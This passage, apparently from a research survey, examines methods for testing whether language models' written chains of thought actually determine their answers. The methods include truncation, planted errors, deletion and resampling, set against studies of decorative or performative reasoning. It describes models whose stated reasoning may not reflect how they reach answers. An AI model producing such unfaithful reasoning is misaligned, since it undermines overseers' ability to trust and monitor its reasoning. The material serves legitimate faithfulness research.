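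3. After each cut, append a fixed cue that asks for the single most likely answer, and record which option the model now favours.
4. Plot how often this option matches the answer after the full chain, against the share of the chain kept.

A curve that starts high means that the written reasoning rarely changes the answer. A sudden rise shows which sentence makes the difference.

Lanham and colleagues summarise each curve by the *area over the curve*. If A(k) is the agreement after k of n sentences, and straight lines join the points, then

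area over the curve = 1 − (1/n) Σ [A(k − 1) + A(k)] / 2, summed over k = 1 to n

Suppose that on the bare currency questions the model writes four sentences: it restates the question, names the country, names the currency and picks an option.

| Sentences kept | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the final answer | 40% | 40% | 60% | 100% | 100% |

The area under this curve is (0.2 + 0.4 + 0.6 + 1 + 0.5) / 4 = 0.675, so the area over it is 0.325. When chains differ in length, Lanham and colleagues calculate the area over the curve for each length and weight it by the share of chains of that length. This area can't normally reach 1, because even a model that guesses among four options will match its final answer about a quarter of the time.

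### Early results across tasks and model sizes

The areas varied widely between tasks.

| Task | Area over the curve | Accuracy without a chain | Accuracy with a chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra word problems) | 0.44 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic questions) | 0.26 | 42% | 43% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 0.12 | 68% | 71% |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) | 0.12 | 71% | 66% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 96% | 96% |

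The chain changed the answer more than 60% of the time on AQuA but less than 10% of the time on ARC Easy. The lower rate is unsurprising because the model could already answer almost every ARC Easy question without the chain.

Agreement and accuracy need separate curves. On LogiQA, the chain changed many answers but raised accuracy by only one point, so it must have made nearly as many correct answers wrong as it corrected. A large area over the agreement curve is evidence that the model's answers depend on its written reasoning. Testing whether accuracy also depends on that reasoning requires plotting accuracy after each cut.

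Lanham and colleagues compared model sizes only by removing the whole chain. On seven of the eight tasks, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer more often than the 175-billion-parameter model did. On addition problems, answers changed less often with larger models and with easier sums. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (2024) applied the measure to three families of open models and suggested that larger models may already store the knowledge the chain would supply, which could confound the measure. A flat curve may therefore reflect a model's stored knowledge rather than how it uses its written reasoning.

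### Reasoning models often settle early

Newer reasoning models write much longer chains, often with several attempts and rechecks. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) made DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B answer before they had finished reasoning. They also used a second language model to check whether the unfinished reasoning had reached an answer.

On MMLU-Redux, a set of exam questions that mostly require recall, the forced answers usually matched the final one from the start, long before the reader could identify an answer in the text. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the forced answers gradually became more accurate, and for DeepSeek-R1 they improved at almost the same rate as the reader. The contrast between the two sets was weaker for GPT-OSS.

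In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) looked for the sentence at which the answer settles. They cut each chain after every sentence, forced an answer, and recorded the probability p(i) of the model's preferred first answer token after sentence i. The *commitment boundary* is the sentence with the largest increase, p(i) − p(i − 1). In 3,119 chains by gpt-oss-20b, the largest increase was typically 4.6 times the second largest, which is evidence that answers settle suddenly. The definition alone doesn't show this, because every chain has a largest increase even if the model becomes confident gradually.

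The boundary's position depended mainly on the model. Gemma 4 26B reached it after 13–23% of the chain, depending on the benchmark, and gpt-oss-20b after 43–68%. Boppana and colleagues instead emphasise question difficulty. The two papers may differ partly because Scalena and colleagues dropped every question the model answered correctly without a chain, which removed many of the easy questions behind Boppana and colleagues' result. Without this filter, the boundary would probably come earlier.

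### What the rest of the chain may still do

If the answer stops changing halfway through a chain, the second half may have no effect on the output. It may also contain a check that happened to confirm the answer, or it may matter only for the few questions where the early answer is wrong.

Suppose the answer forced halfway through the reasoning matches the final answer on 95 of 100 questions. On the other five, the second half of the reasoning corrects four wrong answers and makes one right answer wrong. The curve looks almost flat, but the second half still raises accuracy by three points. It could matter much more in a harder context, where more early answers are wrong. The report should therefore count how many answers the remaining reasoning corrects and how many it makes wrong after each cut, as in the earlier ablation example.

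Boppana and colleagues describe a case in which DeepSeek-R1 was given a question about printing part of a list in Python 3. A probe on the model's activations showed about 90% confidence in an answer based on Python 2 syntax. At step 38, the reasoning covered the differences between the two versions, and the model switched to the correct answer. Stopping the chain when confidence reached 90% would have given the wrong answer.

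Scalena and colleagues call the reasoning after the boundary *epiphenomenal*, meaning it has little or no effect on the answer. They tested this on competition mathematics problems by changing some of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's chains and forcing a new answer.

| Numbers changed | Same answer, changes before the boundary | Same answer, changes after the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
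| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The last column is evidence against the strongest version of their claim. When half of the later numbers were wrong, 28% of the answers changed, so the model was still using that text, possibly because later sentences often restate the answer and the model copies the altered number. Later text can therefore affect the answer when it contains an error, even if cutting it changes nothing.

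The two columns also come from different tests. For changes before the boundary, Scalena and colleagues removed everything after it, so the model had no intact text to recover from. For changes after the boundary, they kept the whole chain, including the correct earlier part. Keeping the later text in both tests would give a fairer comparison.

Scalena and colleagues point out that the cue pushes the model to commit to an answer it might otherwise have reconsidered, so a forced answer is not quite the same as a decision. They add that later reasoning could have effects that the final answer doesn't show, such as helping with a follow-up question.

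### Letting the model continue after the cut

The experimenter can also let the model keep writing from the cut instead of forcing an answer. This lets the model rebuild the missing step. For example, if the text ends just before "Paris is in France", the model may write that sentence again. Forcing an answer tests only what the model can already do at the cut.

Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency*, tested whether a model repeating its answer is a sign that the answer is right. They cut chains of reasoning after 75% of their tokens and let the model finish them again. In all 20 combinations of five models and four benchmarks, the models repeated correct answers more often than wrong ones.

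| Model and benchmark | Correct answers repeated | Wrong answers repeated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 95.5% | 61.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, FrontierScience-Olympiad | 66.0% | 22.3% |
| Nemotron2-9B, FrontierScience-Olympiad | 45.0% | 37.5% |

These averages cover only problems where the model gave both correct and wrong answers. Correct answers were more stable on easier problems, while the stability of wrong answers depended much less on difficulty.

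The repeat rate can be high even when the kept text didn't determine the answer. If a model solves a problem on 80% of its attempts, a new chain will repeat a correct answer 80% of the time and a wrong one at most 20%. It is therefore more useful to compare continuing from the cut with starting again with no chain. GPT-OSS-120B solves about 34% of the FrontierScience-Olympiad problems per attempt but repeated 66% of its correct answers, so the kept text probably helped.

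Using both tests at the same cut gives more information than either one alone.

| Forced answer | Answer after continuing | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| same | same | The model can reach the answer without the removed text |
| different | same | The removed text matters, and the model can rebuild it |
| same | different | The answer was available at the cut, but further reasoning can overturn it |
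| different | different | The model needs something in the removed text that it doesn't reliably rebuild, or its original answer was partly luck |

Continuations vary, so the experimenter should sample several for each cut and check whether the new text includes the country. If it does, a correct answer doesn't show whether the model needs that step. If the model answers correctly without writing the country down, it doesn't need the written step, although it may still compute the country in its activations.

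### Comparing chains of different length and difficulty

After a travel story, the model might begin its reasoning by summarising the story, or end it by checking its answer against the story. Either addition changes the area over the curve, even if the model relies on the country exactly as before. The table shows the four-sentence example with added sentences that don't affect agreement.

| Chain | Area over the curve |
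|---|---|
| The original four sentences | 0.33 |
| Four sentences of checking added at the end | 0.16 |
| Four sentences of summary added at the start | 0.46 |

In all three chains, naming the country raises agreement from 40% to 60%. It is therefore better to align the curves at the sentence that states the step's result and compare agreement just before and after it. Chains in the new context that never state the country can't be aligned this way, so the report should count them separately.

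Differences in difficulty are harder to remove. Suppose that when the question follows the story, agreement is already 90% before the model names the country and rises to 93% afterwards. That is a rise of 3 points, compared with 20 on the bare questions. But agreement could have risen by at most 10 points, so naming the country closed 30% of the remaining gap, compared with 33% (20 of 60 points) on the bare questions. As with patching effects, the report should give both the raw rise and the share of the gap closed.

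A more reliable solution is to choose cities that the model gets wrong in both contexts when it answers without a chain. Written reasoning has the most room to help on these questions. As with the filter for correct answers, the report should also give results for all cities.

The cue also needs a control, which is to force an answer after the complete chain and check that it matches the original answer in both contexts. Boppana and colleagues found that in smaller versions of DeepSeek-R1, forced answers stayed poor for much of the chain, while probes on the activations already predicted the final answer better. They suggest the cue may be too unlike the text these models normally write. A low curve can therefore mean that the model responds badly to the interruption.

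### When the cut breaks the format

A study of conflicting evidence shows how large this problem can be. Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?*, gave Gemini 2.5 Flash 2,250 questions, each with a retrieved passage that they had altered to mislead it. Their prompt told the model to work in five written steps:

1. Give the answer that the passage implies.
2. Give the answer from its own knowledge.
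3. Compare the two.
4. Find the claim that causes any conflict, and judge it.
5. Resolve the conflict and answer.

Accuracy was 78.1% with all five steps and 63.0% with a standard prompt containing the same passages. When Chen and colleagues cut the reasoning after step 2 and forced an answer, accuracy fell to 32.6%. They report this as a relative loss of (78.1 − 32.6) / 78.1 = 58.3%, which seems to show that the model relies heavily on the last three steps.

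However, the same model averaged 44.7% with no passage and no written steps, and removing three steps should not normally lower its score below that. Chen and colleagues think the cut left the model partway through a required output format, unable to reach the marker that introduces the final answer. The model still scored 63.0% with the standard prompt, which included the same misleading passage, so the passage alone may not explain the low score. Another possibility is that stopping after step 2 left the passage's wrong answer written out with no later step to reject it.

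When Chen and colleagues replaced the five steps with five empty ones, such as restating the question, accuracy was only 40.1%, which also points to the format. They say they would need to count unreadable outputs before attributing this drop to the model's reasoning. The same count would help interpret the truncated runs. For example, if 40% of those outputs contained no readable answer, overall accuracy would be about 32% even if 54% of the readable answers were correct.

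To separate the effect of losing steps 3 to 5 from the effect of breaking the format, an experimenter could complete the format by hand after the cut and supply the answer marker. They could also keep all five headings but leave the last three empty. If accuracy then rose to around 63%, most of the apparent dependence on steps 3 to 5 would have come from the broken format.

Chen and colleagues also tried the five-step prompt on three Claude models, which changes the model instead of the questions.

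| Model | Standard prompt | Five steps |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79.0% | 81.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79.4% | 82.0% |

Accuracy improved on all three, with no sign of a matching dependence on the written steps. This comparison used a planted error instead of cutting the reasoning short. The error lowered Gemini's accuracy by 64.1% in relative terms, while the Claude models' results ranged from a 7% loss to a 3% gain. The planted text also told the model to trust the passage completely, so part of Gemini's loss may come from following that instruction.

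Chen and colleagues didn't run paired significance tests on the accuracy gains or an equivalence test on the effect of the planted error. The results still give a reason not to infer from accuracy that the models' answers depended on their written reasoning. The Claude models may have benefited from writing a longer answer or from the structure of the prompt, without using the conclusion they wrote in the final step.

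## Corrupting, deleting and rewriting written steps

To test the effect of one sentence in a chain of thought, such as "Paris is in France", an experimenter can edit it and see whether the answer changes. Cutting the chain short can't isolate that effect because it removes every sentence after the cut. Lanham and colleagues planted mistakes, paraphrased the reasoning and replaced it with filler. Other researchers delete a step or have the model write it again.

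| Edit | What replaces "Paris is in France." | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Planted error | "Paris is in Japan." | Whether the answer follows the written country |
| Deletion | Nothing | Whether the model can do without the sentence |
| Paraphrase | "France is the country that contains Paris." | Whether the answer depends on the wording |
| Filler | A row of dots of the same length | Whether extra tokens help without any content |
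| Resampling | A new sentence from the model | How the answer varies with what the model might have written |

The planted error is the closest to patching, because if the model uses the written step, its answer should change to a specific new one, the yen. A paraphrase is mainly useful as a control. If it changes as many answers as the planted error does, the model is probably reacting to the edit itself rather than to the country. Filler tests whether length alone helps, since every extra token gives the model another pass through its layers.

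The experimenter also has to decide what to do with the rest of the chain. Suppose the next sentence is "Its currency is the euro." If that sentence stays, the model can copy the euro from it, whatever country the edited step names. Cutting the chain after the edit and forcing an answer prevents copying, but it also stops the model from using the country in a later sentence. If the model continues writing after the edit, it can use the wrong country or correct it.

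### Text the model would not have written

A model would almost never write "Paris is in Japan" on its own, so it might ignore the sentence as a slip even if it would have relied on a more plausible mistake of its own. It might also follow the sentence because it treats the question as being about a fictional world. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) acknowledge this problem with their own edits, some of which confidently assert a wrong option. They argue that such edits still resemble the wrong text a model can receive from a search tool, a document or another AI agent.

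A limit on perplexity, like the one Ye and colleagues use, removes the strangest edits but can miss a single odd word. In a chain of 100 tokens, making one token 5,000 times less likely raises the chain's perplexity by only about 9% if nothing else changes. Their limit for arithmetic allows an increase of 50%.

Resampling avoids unnatural text. The experimenter cuts the chain just before the step, lets the model finish it many times, and compares the answers from continuations with and without the step. *Thought Anchors* (2025) used 100 continuations to estimate how much each sentence mattered, and found that sentences that plan the solution or backtrack from an earlier idea were important.

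Suppose that 90 of 100 continuations name France and 81 of those reach the euro, while the other ten name no country and six of them reach the euro. The rates are 90% and 60%, which suggests that naming the country helps, but ten continuations are too few to be sure, and they may differ from the others in more than the missing country. Resampling can't replace the planted error here, because the model may never write "Japan" in any sample. The model may also leave out the country at first and write it two sentences later. *Thought Branches* (2025) deals with this by resampling again whenever the removed content reappears.

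### The True-Thinking Score

Editing one step may leave the answer unchanged because the earlier steps already contain enough to reach it. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, therefore test each step twice, first with the earlier steps intact and then with errors in those steps too. They stop the chain right after the step, add the cue "The final result is", and record the probability p that the model then assigns to the answer it gives after its full chain.

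effect with earlier steps intact: E₁ = p(original step) − p(altered step)
effect with earlier steps altered: E₀ = p(original step) − p(altered step)
True-Thinking Score = (|E₁| + |E₀|) / 2

In an invented example, a model has to find the price of six boxes of four pens at 3 euros a pen. It writes "6 × 4 = 24 pens", "24 × 3 = 72 euros", and "One box costs 12 euros, so six boxes cost 72 euros." The third step is the one under test.

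| Earlier steps | p with original third step | p with altered third step | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.01 |
| Altered | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.60 |

The score is (0.01 + 0.60) / 2 = 0.305. Altering only the third step barely affects the answer, because the second step already gives 72. When the first two steps contain errors, the third is the only sentence with the right price, and the model usually follows it. So the model can use the third step, but didn't need it to answer in the original chain. A step whose effects were both 0.305 would get the same score, so a report should give both effects. Zhao and colleagues found that the two often differ.

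The May 2026 version of the paper covers eleven models. On MATH, a set of competition problems, nearly 60% of the steps written by Qwen3.6-35B scored at most 0.005, compared with about 35% for Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B. Zhao and colleagues call steps that score this low *decorative*.

A score of 0.005 means that altering the step changed the answer's probability by half a percentage point on average. The scores are continuous, and most are low. On another set of competition problems, the average for a seven-billion-parameter model was about 0.03, and only 6.4% of steps scored above 0.3. To look for a natural boundary, the researchers computed the average difference in activations between steps that scored zero and steps in a higher range. They then tested whether adding this difference to the activations of altered steps made the model follow them. Adding it had almost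 no effect when the higher range was below 0.03, so they suggest that the model treats such steps much like those that scored zero. That would put the boundary at about 0.03, six times as high as 0.005, but the evidence is indirect and comes from one small model.

The threshold can also be too high. If altering a step lowers the answer's probability from 99.99% to 99.9%, the effect is only 0.0009, but the log-odds fall by 2.3. As with patching, comparing probabilities can therefore mislead when the model is more confident in one context than in the other.

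Forcing the model to answer right after a step creates another problem. The model needs "6 × 4 = 24 pens" for its second step, but after only the first step, it may be equally unlikely to answer 72 whether that step contains 24 or 26. The first step would then get a low score even though the final answer depends on it. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their method may miss some routes from a step to the answer.

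The score also depends on small numerical changes. The researchers add or subtract 1, 2 or 3 from the numbers in a step, which is a large change to 4 but a tiny one to 4,000. When a step contains no numbers, they delete it, so the score mixes two kinds of edit. They alter earlier steps only by changing the numbers, so in a chain without any, such as one about Paris and the euro, the "altered" earlier steps would be the same as the originals. For questions about everyday knowledge, they have GPT-5 rewrite the step, for example by replacing "bookstores" with "train stations". Comparing contexts requires using the same kind of edit in both.

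Removing many low-scoring steps together gives better evidence that they matter little. Nemotron3-Super-120B kept most of its accuracy on MATH when the researchers removed the lowest-scoring half of its steps, but lost accuracy quickly when they removed the highest-scoring ones. If the low-scoring steps had mostly been backups for one another, removing them together should have reduced accuracy more.

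### Deleting one sentence at a time

Deletion requires no access to probabilities, so it also works on commercial models. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) applied it to 16 models. It measured necessity by deleting one sentence at a time and counting how often the answer changed. It measured sufficiency by showing the model each sentence alone and counting how often it gave the original answer. The table gives results for four models on school mathematics and on judging whether film reviews are positive or negative.

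| Model | Mathematics: necessity | Mathematics: sufficiency | Reviews: necessity | Reviews: sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 8.8% | 80.3% | 0.1% | 98.2% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 1.4% | 90.9% | 16.5% | 79.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 91.3% | 5.7% | 39.8% | 44.3% |
| o4-mini | 87.5% | 1.7% | 88.3% | 1.6% |

Basu and Chakraborty conclude that written steps matter most in models that learned to reason by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, and they put o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 in this group. But o4-mini's result on reviews is suspicious. With only two possible answers, even guessing would match the original answer about half the time. A rate of 1.6% means that o4-mini either chose the opposite answer almost every time or often gave no readable answer. Unreadable outputs would also explain the 88.3% if the scoring counted them as changed answers.

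The same question arises for Kimi-K2.5, which scored 0% on reviews under three different prompts when it had to answer without reasoning. Guessing would have scored about 50%, yet Basu and Chakraborty take the 0% as proof that the model can't do the task without reasoning. As with the truncated chains in the previous section, knowing how many outputs were unreadable would help answer the question.

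A low rate of changed answers is also hard to interpret, because a chain often contains the same information twice. If an experimenter deletes "6 × 4 = 24 pens", 24 still appears in "24 × 3 = 72 euros". Two independent routes to the answer are enough to cause a low rate, as in the earlier example with routes A and B. Basu and Chakraborty argue that redundancy can't explain GPT-5.4's 0.1% on reviews because it would require at least 1,000 independent routes, but their inequality gives 1,000 as the maximum. To test for redundancy, the experimenter can delete every sentence that contains the value or depends on it.

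In a more controlled experiment, Basu and Chakraborty wrote 100 short reviews with a single clue to the opinion and 100 with conflicting clues, such as terrible acting but a beautiful story. For three models whose steps had seemed unimportant, deleting a sentence from the written reasoning changed 3–18% of answers with one clue and 28–35% with conflicting clues. The models may rely more on their written reasoning when the clues conflict, or they may just be less certain, so that any disturbance changes more answers. Deleting an irrelevant sentence from the reasoning for both kinds of review would help separate these explanations.

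### Ignored, repaired or followed

When a planted error leaves the answer unchanged, the model may have ignored the step, or noticed the error and repaired it. Forcing an answer can't show which happened, but letting the model continue sometimes can. For example, the experimenter can replace the country with Japan, cut everything after it and let the model go on.

| Continuation after "Paris is in Japan." | Answer | Likely meaning |
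|---|---|---|
| "Japan uses the yen." | yen | The model followed the step |
| "Wait, Paris is in France, so the currency is the euro." | euro | The model read the step and repaired it |
| "The currency is the euro." | euro | The model ignored the step, or repaired it without saying so |

The second continuation is evidence that the model reads the sentence, and in it the model writes the country again before giving the currency. Counting it as evidence that the step is unused would be a mistake.

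Jia and Mu sorted 21,238 continuations into these three groups. They identified those that followed the error largely by the final answer, and mostly relied on another language model to judge the rest. Among the 15,336 continuations that had not followed the error, the share judged to have ignored it ranged from 4% to 89%, depending on which of four versions of the prompt the judge was given.

Two people then labelled 500 continuations without seeing the existing labels. They agreed with each other on 97% of them, but their consensus matched the paper's labels on only 76%. In most of the disagreements, the paper's label was "repair" but both people thought the model had ignored the error. On the simpler question of whether the model had followed the error, their consensus matched the paper's labels 96% of the time. The number of followed errors is therefore the safest result to compare between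 contexts. The number of repairs is reliable only if "repair" is defined strictly, for example as a continuation that explicitly rejects the wrong value.

Even a strict definition can't show whether a model has silently corrected an error. When corrupting a step leaves the answer unchanged, the model may also be unable to work with the altered text. Saffarini's *Decorative Chain-of-Thought* checked this by asking eleven models for two answers, one that followed the corrupted reasoning and one worked out from scratch. In roughly a fifth of trials, an error in the model's own reasoning didn't change its answer, although the model could repeat the corrupted reasoning on request.

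Saffarini also asked the models whether a corrupted chain contained an error. They found it in 1.5% of trials without a hint and 4.1% with one, so deliberate repair seems unlikely to explain most of the unchanged answers. But a model might correct a value while writing and still fail to report the error when asked. When Saffarini used a template with numbered steps, the apparent detection rate rose above 95%, because the models could succeed by matching pieces of text.

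### Task difficulty as a change of context

A model that can easily answer a question without its written reasoning should be less likely to follow an error in that reasoning. Jia and Mu tested this by treating harder tasks as new contexts. Their main model was Gemma-2-9B, and the tasks were school mathematics (GSM8K), exam questions (MMLU) and a collection of difficult reasoning problems (BIG-Bench Hard). They kept questions that the model had answered correctly in at least three steps, then altered one step either a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through the reasoning.

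| Task | Accuracy before edits | Ignored | Repaired | Followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 86.5% | 94.5% | 1.6% | 3.9% |
| MMLU | 74.8% | 41.5% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 57.9% | 37.4% | 21.7% | 40.9% |

The model followed errors about ten times as often on the hardest set as on the easiest. But the edits on GSM8K changed a number or an operation, while those on the other two sets changed the text, such as by asserting a wrong answer or ruling out the right one. Jia and Mu used text edits on GSM8K and numerical edits on the multistep arithmetic problems in BIG-Bench Hard to separate the effect of difficulty from that of the kind of edit.

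| Errors followed | GSM8K | Multistep arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical edit | 3.9% | 64.5% |
| Text edit | 6.5% | 18.6% |

With either kind of edit, the model followed more errors on the harder task. The kind of edit also made a 46-point difference on multistep arithmetic. In a regression on 28,584 continuations, difficulty accounts for 98.8% of the explained variation and the kind of edit for only 0.8%. The latter share is small partly because only 939 of the continuations came from numerical edits to multistep arithmetic. On two other tasks in the collection, numerical edits had less effect than text edits. Jia and Mu suggest that changing a number matters only when the task depends on arithmetic.

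The exam questions provide cleaner evidence because they all have four options and received the same kinds of edit. Across 29 subjects, the share of planted errors that the model followed ranged from 7.5% in high-school psychology to 53.7% in global facts, and tended to be higher in harder subjects. Words from the edits also reappeared more often in continuations that ended with a wrong answer than in those that ignored the error. This suggests that the model was using the planted text, not just failing to repeat a lucky guess.

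The true difference between tasks may be smaller than the first table suggests. The people who checked the labels found that the automatic scoring had marked some correct answers on BIG-Bench Hard as wrong. In a random sample, they judged that the model had followed the error in 24% of cases on that task, compared with 44% under the paper's labels. The order of the tasks stayed the same, with 15% on MMLU and 0% on GSM8K.

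Difficulty also depends on the model. Llama-3.1-8B was less accurate than Gemma on all three sets and followed more errors on each, from 12.4% on GSM8K to 65.5% on BIG-Bench Hard. A seven-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 was also less accurate than Gemma on all three sets, but it followed only 2.7–16.8% of errors. Jia and Mu attribute this low rate to a checking habit the model acquired in training. But they edited the explanation that this model writes after its private reasoning. If that reasoning remained in the prompt, the model could have taken the right answer from it.

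In the currency questions, then, a travel story could change how often the model follows "Paris is in Japan" just by making the question harder or easier. As with early answering, it helps to compare cities whose questions are equally hard in both contexts when the model answers without written reasoning.

### Early and late steps

Studies disagree about where in a chain a step matters most. Jia and Mu found that the model followed 33.5% of errors placed a quarter of the way through the chain, 27.4% of those halfway and 22.5% of those at three quarters. Zhao and colleagues found that later steps scored higher on average. Ye and colleagues found the strongest effect at what they call the *reasoning horizon*, 70–85% of the way through the chain.

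| Study | After the edit | Strongest effect |
|---|---|---|
| Jia and Mu | The model continues writing | Early steps |
| Zhao and colleagues | The model answers immediately | Later steps, on average |
| Ye and colleagues | The model answers immediately, and they compare this with the full original chain | Usually in the last third |

Differences in procedure may explain much of the disagreement. When the model continues writing, it can build more steps on an early error. When it has to answer immediately, a late step is more likely to affect the answer because that step often states the result or comes just before it.

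The reasoning horizon also varies more than the 70–85% range suggests. The table shows the step with the strongest average effect in each of Ye and colleagues' tests.

| Task | Steps | Llama-3.1-8B | DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 8 | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| Bracket matching | 12 | 11 | 11 | 9 |
| Logic | 16 | 16 | 16 | 11 |

Only three of the nine values lie between 70% and 85% of the chain. For Llama and DeepSeek-Coder on the logic task, the horizon is the last step, so no later step could show a decline in influence. Corruption helped Gemma on that task, so its horizon, step 11, is the step where corruption helped least. Corrupting that step increased the right answer's lead by about 23%, while corrupting a later step increased it by 120%.

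Ye and colleagues point out another ambiguity in their design. If corrupting a step and removing everything after it has little effect, the model may not rely on that step, or the earlier steps may already be enough to reach the answer. They suggest replacing the step but keeping the text that follows. The model could then copy a correct value from a later sentence, so both tests are worth running.

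Because a travel story can shift a step's position, the experimenter should again align the chains at the sentence that names the country.

### Agreement between measures

Two measures of whether a model settles on its answer early can be almost unrelated. In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) used the logit lens to estimate after each written step whether a model had already settled on the right answer, then checked whether that answer had appeared in the text. Their timing measure, the share of steps at which these two checks agree, averaged 62% across nine models and seven benchmarks.

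Over 56 combinations of model and benchmark, this measure had a rank correlation of 0.05 with how often the model settled on an answer early. If the combinations were independent, the 95% interval would run from roughly −0.2 to 0.3, so a strong relationship is unlikely but a modest one is possible. The real uncertainty is probably larger, because many combinations share a model or a benchmark. The low correlation is not very surprising, because a model that settles early gets a high timing score if it states its answer immediately but a low one if it keeps writing.

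Neither measure shows whether the later text affects the answer. To test that, Li and colleagues replaced the text of steps where the model seemed to have already settled on its answer. Accuracy changed by only 0.2 percentage points, whereas replacing neighbouring or random steps lowered it more. They also cut chains at these steps, and accuracy was 7.8 points higher than when they cut at random steps. This result is weaker evidence, because cutting after the model has settled on its answer should give higher accuracy than cutting at random, even if the removed text still affects the answer.

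Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026), in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, compared detectors of unfaithful reasoning with human judgments. They used a benchmark in which people had labelled chains as faithful if the stated reasoning had produced the answer and unfaithful if it had not. They scored how well each detector ranked unfaithful chains above faithful ones, using AUROC (also called AUC), where 0.5 is guessing. The table covers 633 chains for which all the measures were available.

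| Detector | All answers | Correct answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the answer is wrong | 0.696 | – | – |
| Language model as judge | 0.771 | 0.832 | 0.635 |
| Effect of removing a step | 0.349 | 0.333 | 0.470 |

Whether the answer was wrong, taken alone, predicted the labels better than most measures designed for the purpose, because 69% of the chains labelled unfaithful in the whole benchmark led to wrong answers. Only the language model did better, scoring 0.782 on the full set. Among the wrong answers, no automatic measure was clearly better than guessing, while the language model still did somewhat better.

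The step-removal measure did worse than guessing because people more often labelled a chain unfaithful when its answer depended heavily on its steps. Reversing the measure would raise its score to 0.651. Angdembay and colleagues suggest that a model that has solved a problem can work out the answer again when a step is missing, while one that has written a justification for an answer it was given can't. On this account, removing a step measures how closely the answer depends on the text, not whether the text describes how the model found the answer.

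The human labels aren't a direct record of the model's computation either. Annotators could read the chain but not the activations, and Angdembay and colleagues think the annotators probably knew whether the answer was correct. So step removal may still measure dependence even if it scores low against these labels. Likewise, a judge calling a chain faithful after a travel story isn't evidence that the answer would change if the chain said "Japan" instead of "France".

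## Testing a step whose job is to catch errors

A checking step can improve an answer only if the answer contains an error. Suppose a model drafts answers to currency questions and checks each one in a further sentence. If 3% of its drafts are wrong and the check fixes 80% of those, removing the check lowers accuracy by 0.03 × 80 = 2.4 percentage points. If the experimenter plants an error in every draft, removing the check lowers accuracy by 80 points.

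The cost of removal also depends on how often the model makes errors, which can differ between contexts.

| Context | Wrong drafts | Share the check fixes | Cost of removing the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare question | 3% | 80% | 2.4 points |
| After a story | 20% | 15% | 3 points |

The check is much worse after a story, yet removing it costs more there because the model makes more errors.

### Detection, false alarms and correction

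To compare a check between contexts, an experimenter needs to measure three rates in both:

- The *detection rate* is the share of wrong drafts that the check rejects.
- The *false-alarm rate* is the share of right drafts that it rejects.
- The *correction rate* is the share of wrong drafts that end in a right answer.

A high detection rate means little without the false-alarm rate, because a check that rejects every draft detects every error. Switching off the CountDown heads similarly made the model reject nearly all its correct solutions. A model that writes "(this works)" after every attempt has a detection rate and a false-alarm rate of zero.

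If e is the share of drafts that are wrong, c the correction rate and h the share of right drafts that the check makes wrong, then

benefit = e × c − (1 − e) × h

If 3% of drafts contain errors, and the step fixes 80% of those but spoils 1% of the correct drafts, it raises accuracy by 2.4 − 0.97 = 1.43 percentage points. The spoiled drafts cancel 40% of the gain, so the test needs plenty of drafts without errors to measure how often the step spoils them.

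The correction rate also needs a baseline, because a model may fix a wrong draft without the check, for instance by solving the problem again. If it fixes 80% of planted errors with the check and 30% without it, the check accounts for 50 percentage points. The formula above assumes the model fixes nothing without the check.

Planting errors also makes the estimate more precise. Without planted errors, only about 30 drafts in 1,000 would be wrong. If the model fixed 24 of them, the 95% interval for the correction rate would run from 63% to 90%. With 300 planted errors and the same correction rate, it would run from 75% to 84%.

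### What reasoning models do after their first answer

In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) measured how much reasoning models gain from checking their own answers. They collected 3,427 solutions to mathematics problems from each of eight models, used a language model to find every line that stated a possible answer, and counted everything after the first such line as reflection. Reflection took up 16.8–47.8% of the tokens but raised accuracy by only 1.4–3.5 points. More than 90% of reflections left the answer unchanged.

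These figures alone don't show whether a check isn't working or just has few errors to catch. The table shows Qwen3-8B's results on an easier and a harder set of problems. The last column is the gain in accuracy divided by the share of first answers that were wrong.

| Problems | First answer right | Final answer right | Net share of errors repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math500 | 92.2% | 97.4% | 67% |
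| AIME 2025 | 67.9% | 70.8% | 9% |

The model had few errors to catch on Math500 and seems to have repaired most of them, but on AIME it had four times as many and repaired very few. The 67% repair rate on Math500 may be too high, because human reviewers rejected about 6% of a sample of the extracted answers. If the language model that extracts answers picks out a line that isn't one, the solution can appear to start wrong and then recover. The 9% rate on AIME may reflect the difficulty of the problems more than the quality of the check, since a model can detect a wrong answer without being able to find the right one.

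Kang and colleagues also stopped Qwen3-8B as soon as a small detector found a first answer. Accuracy fell by 3.8 points on average, close to the 3.5 points the model had gained from reflection. This confirms that the later text affects some answers, but the size of the loss again depends on how many first answers were wrong.

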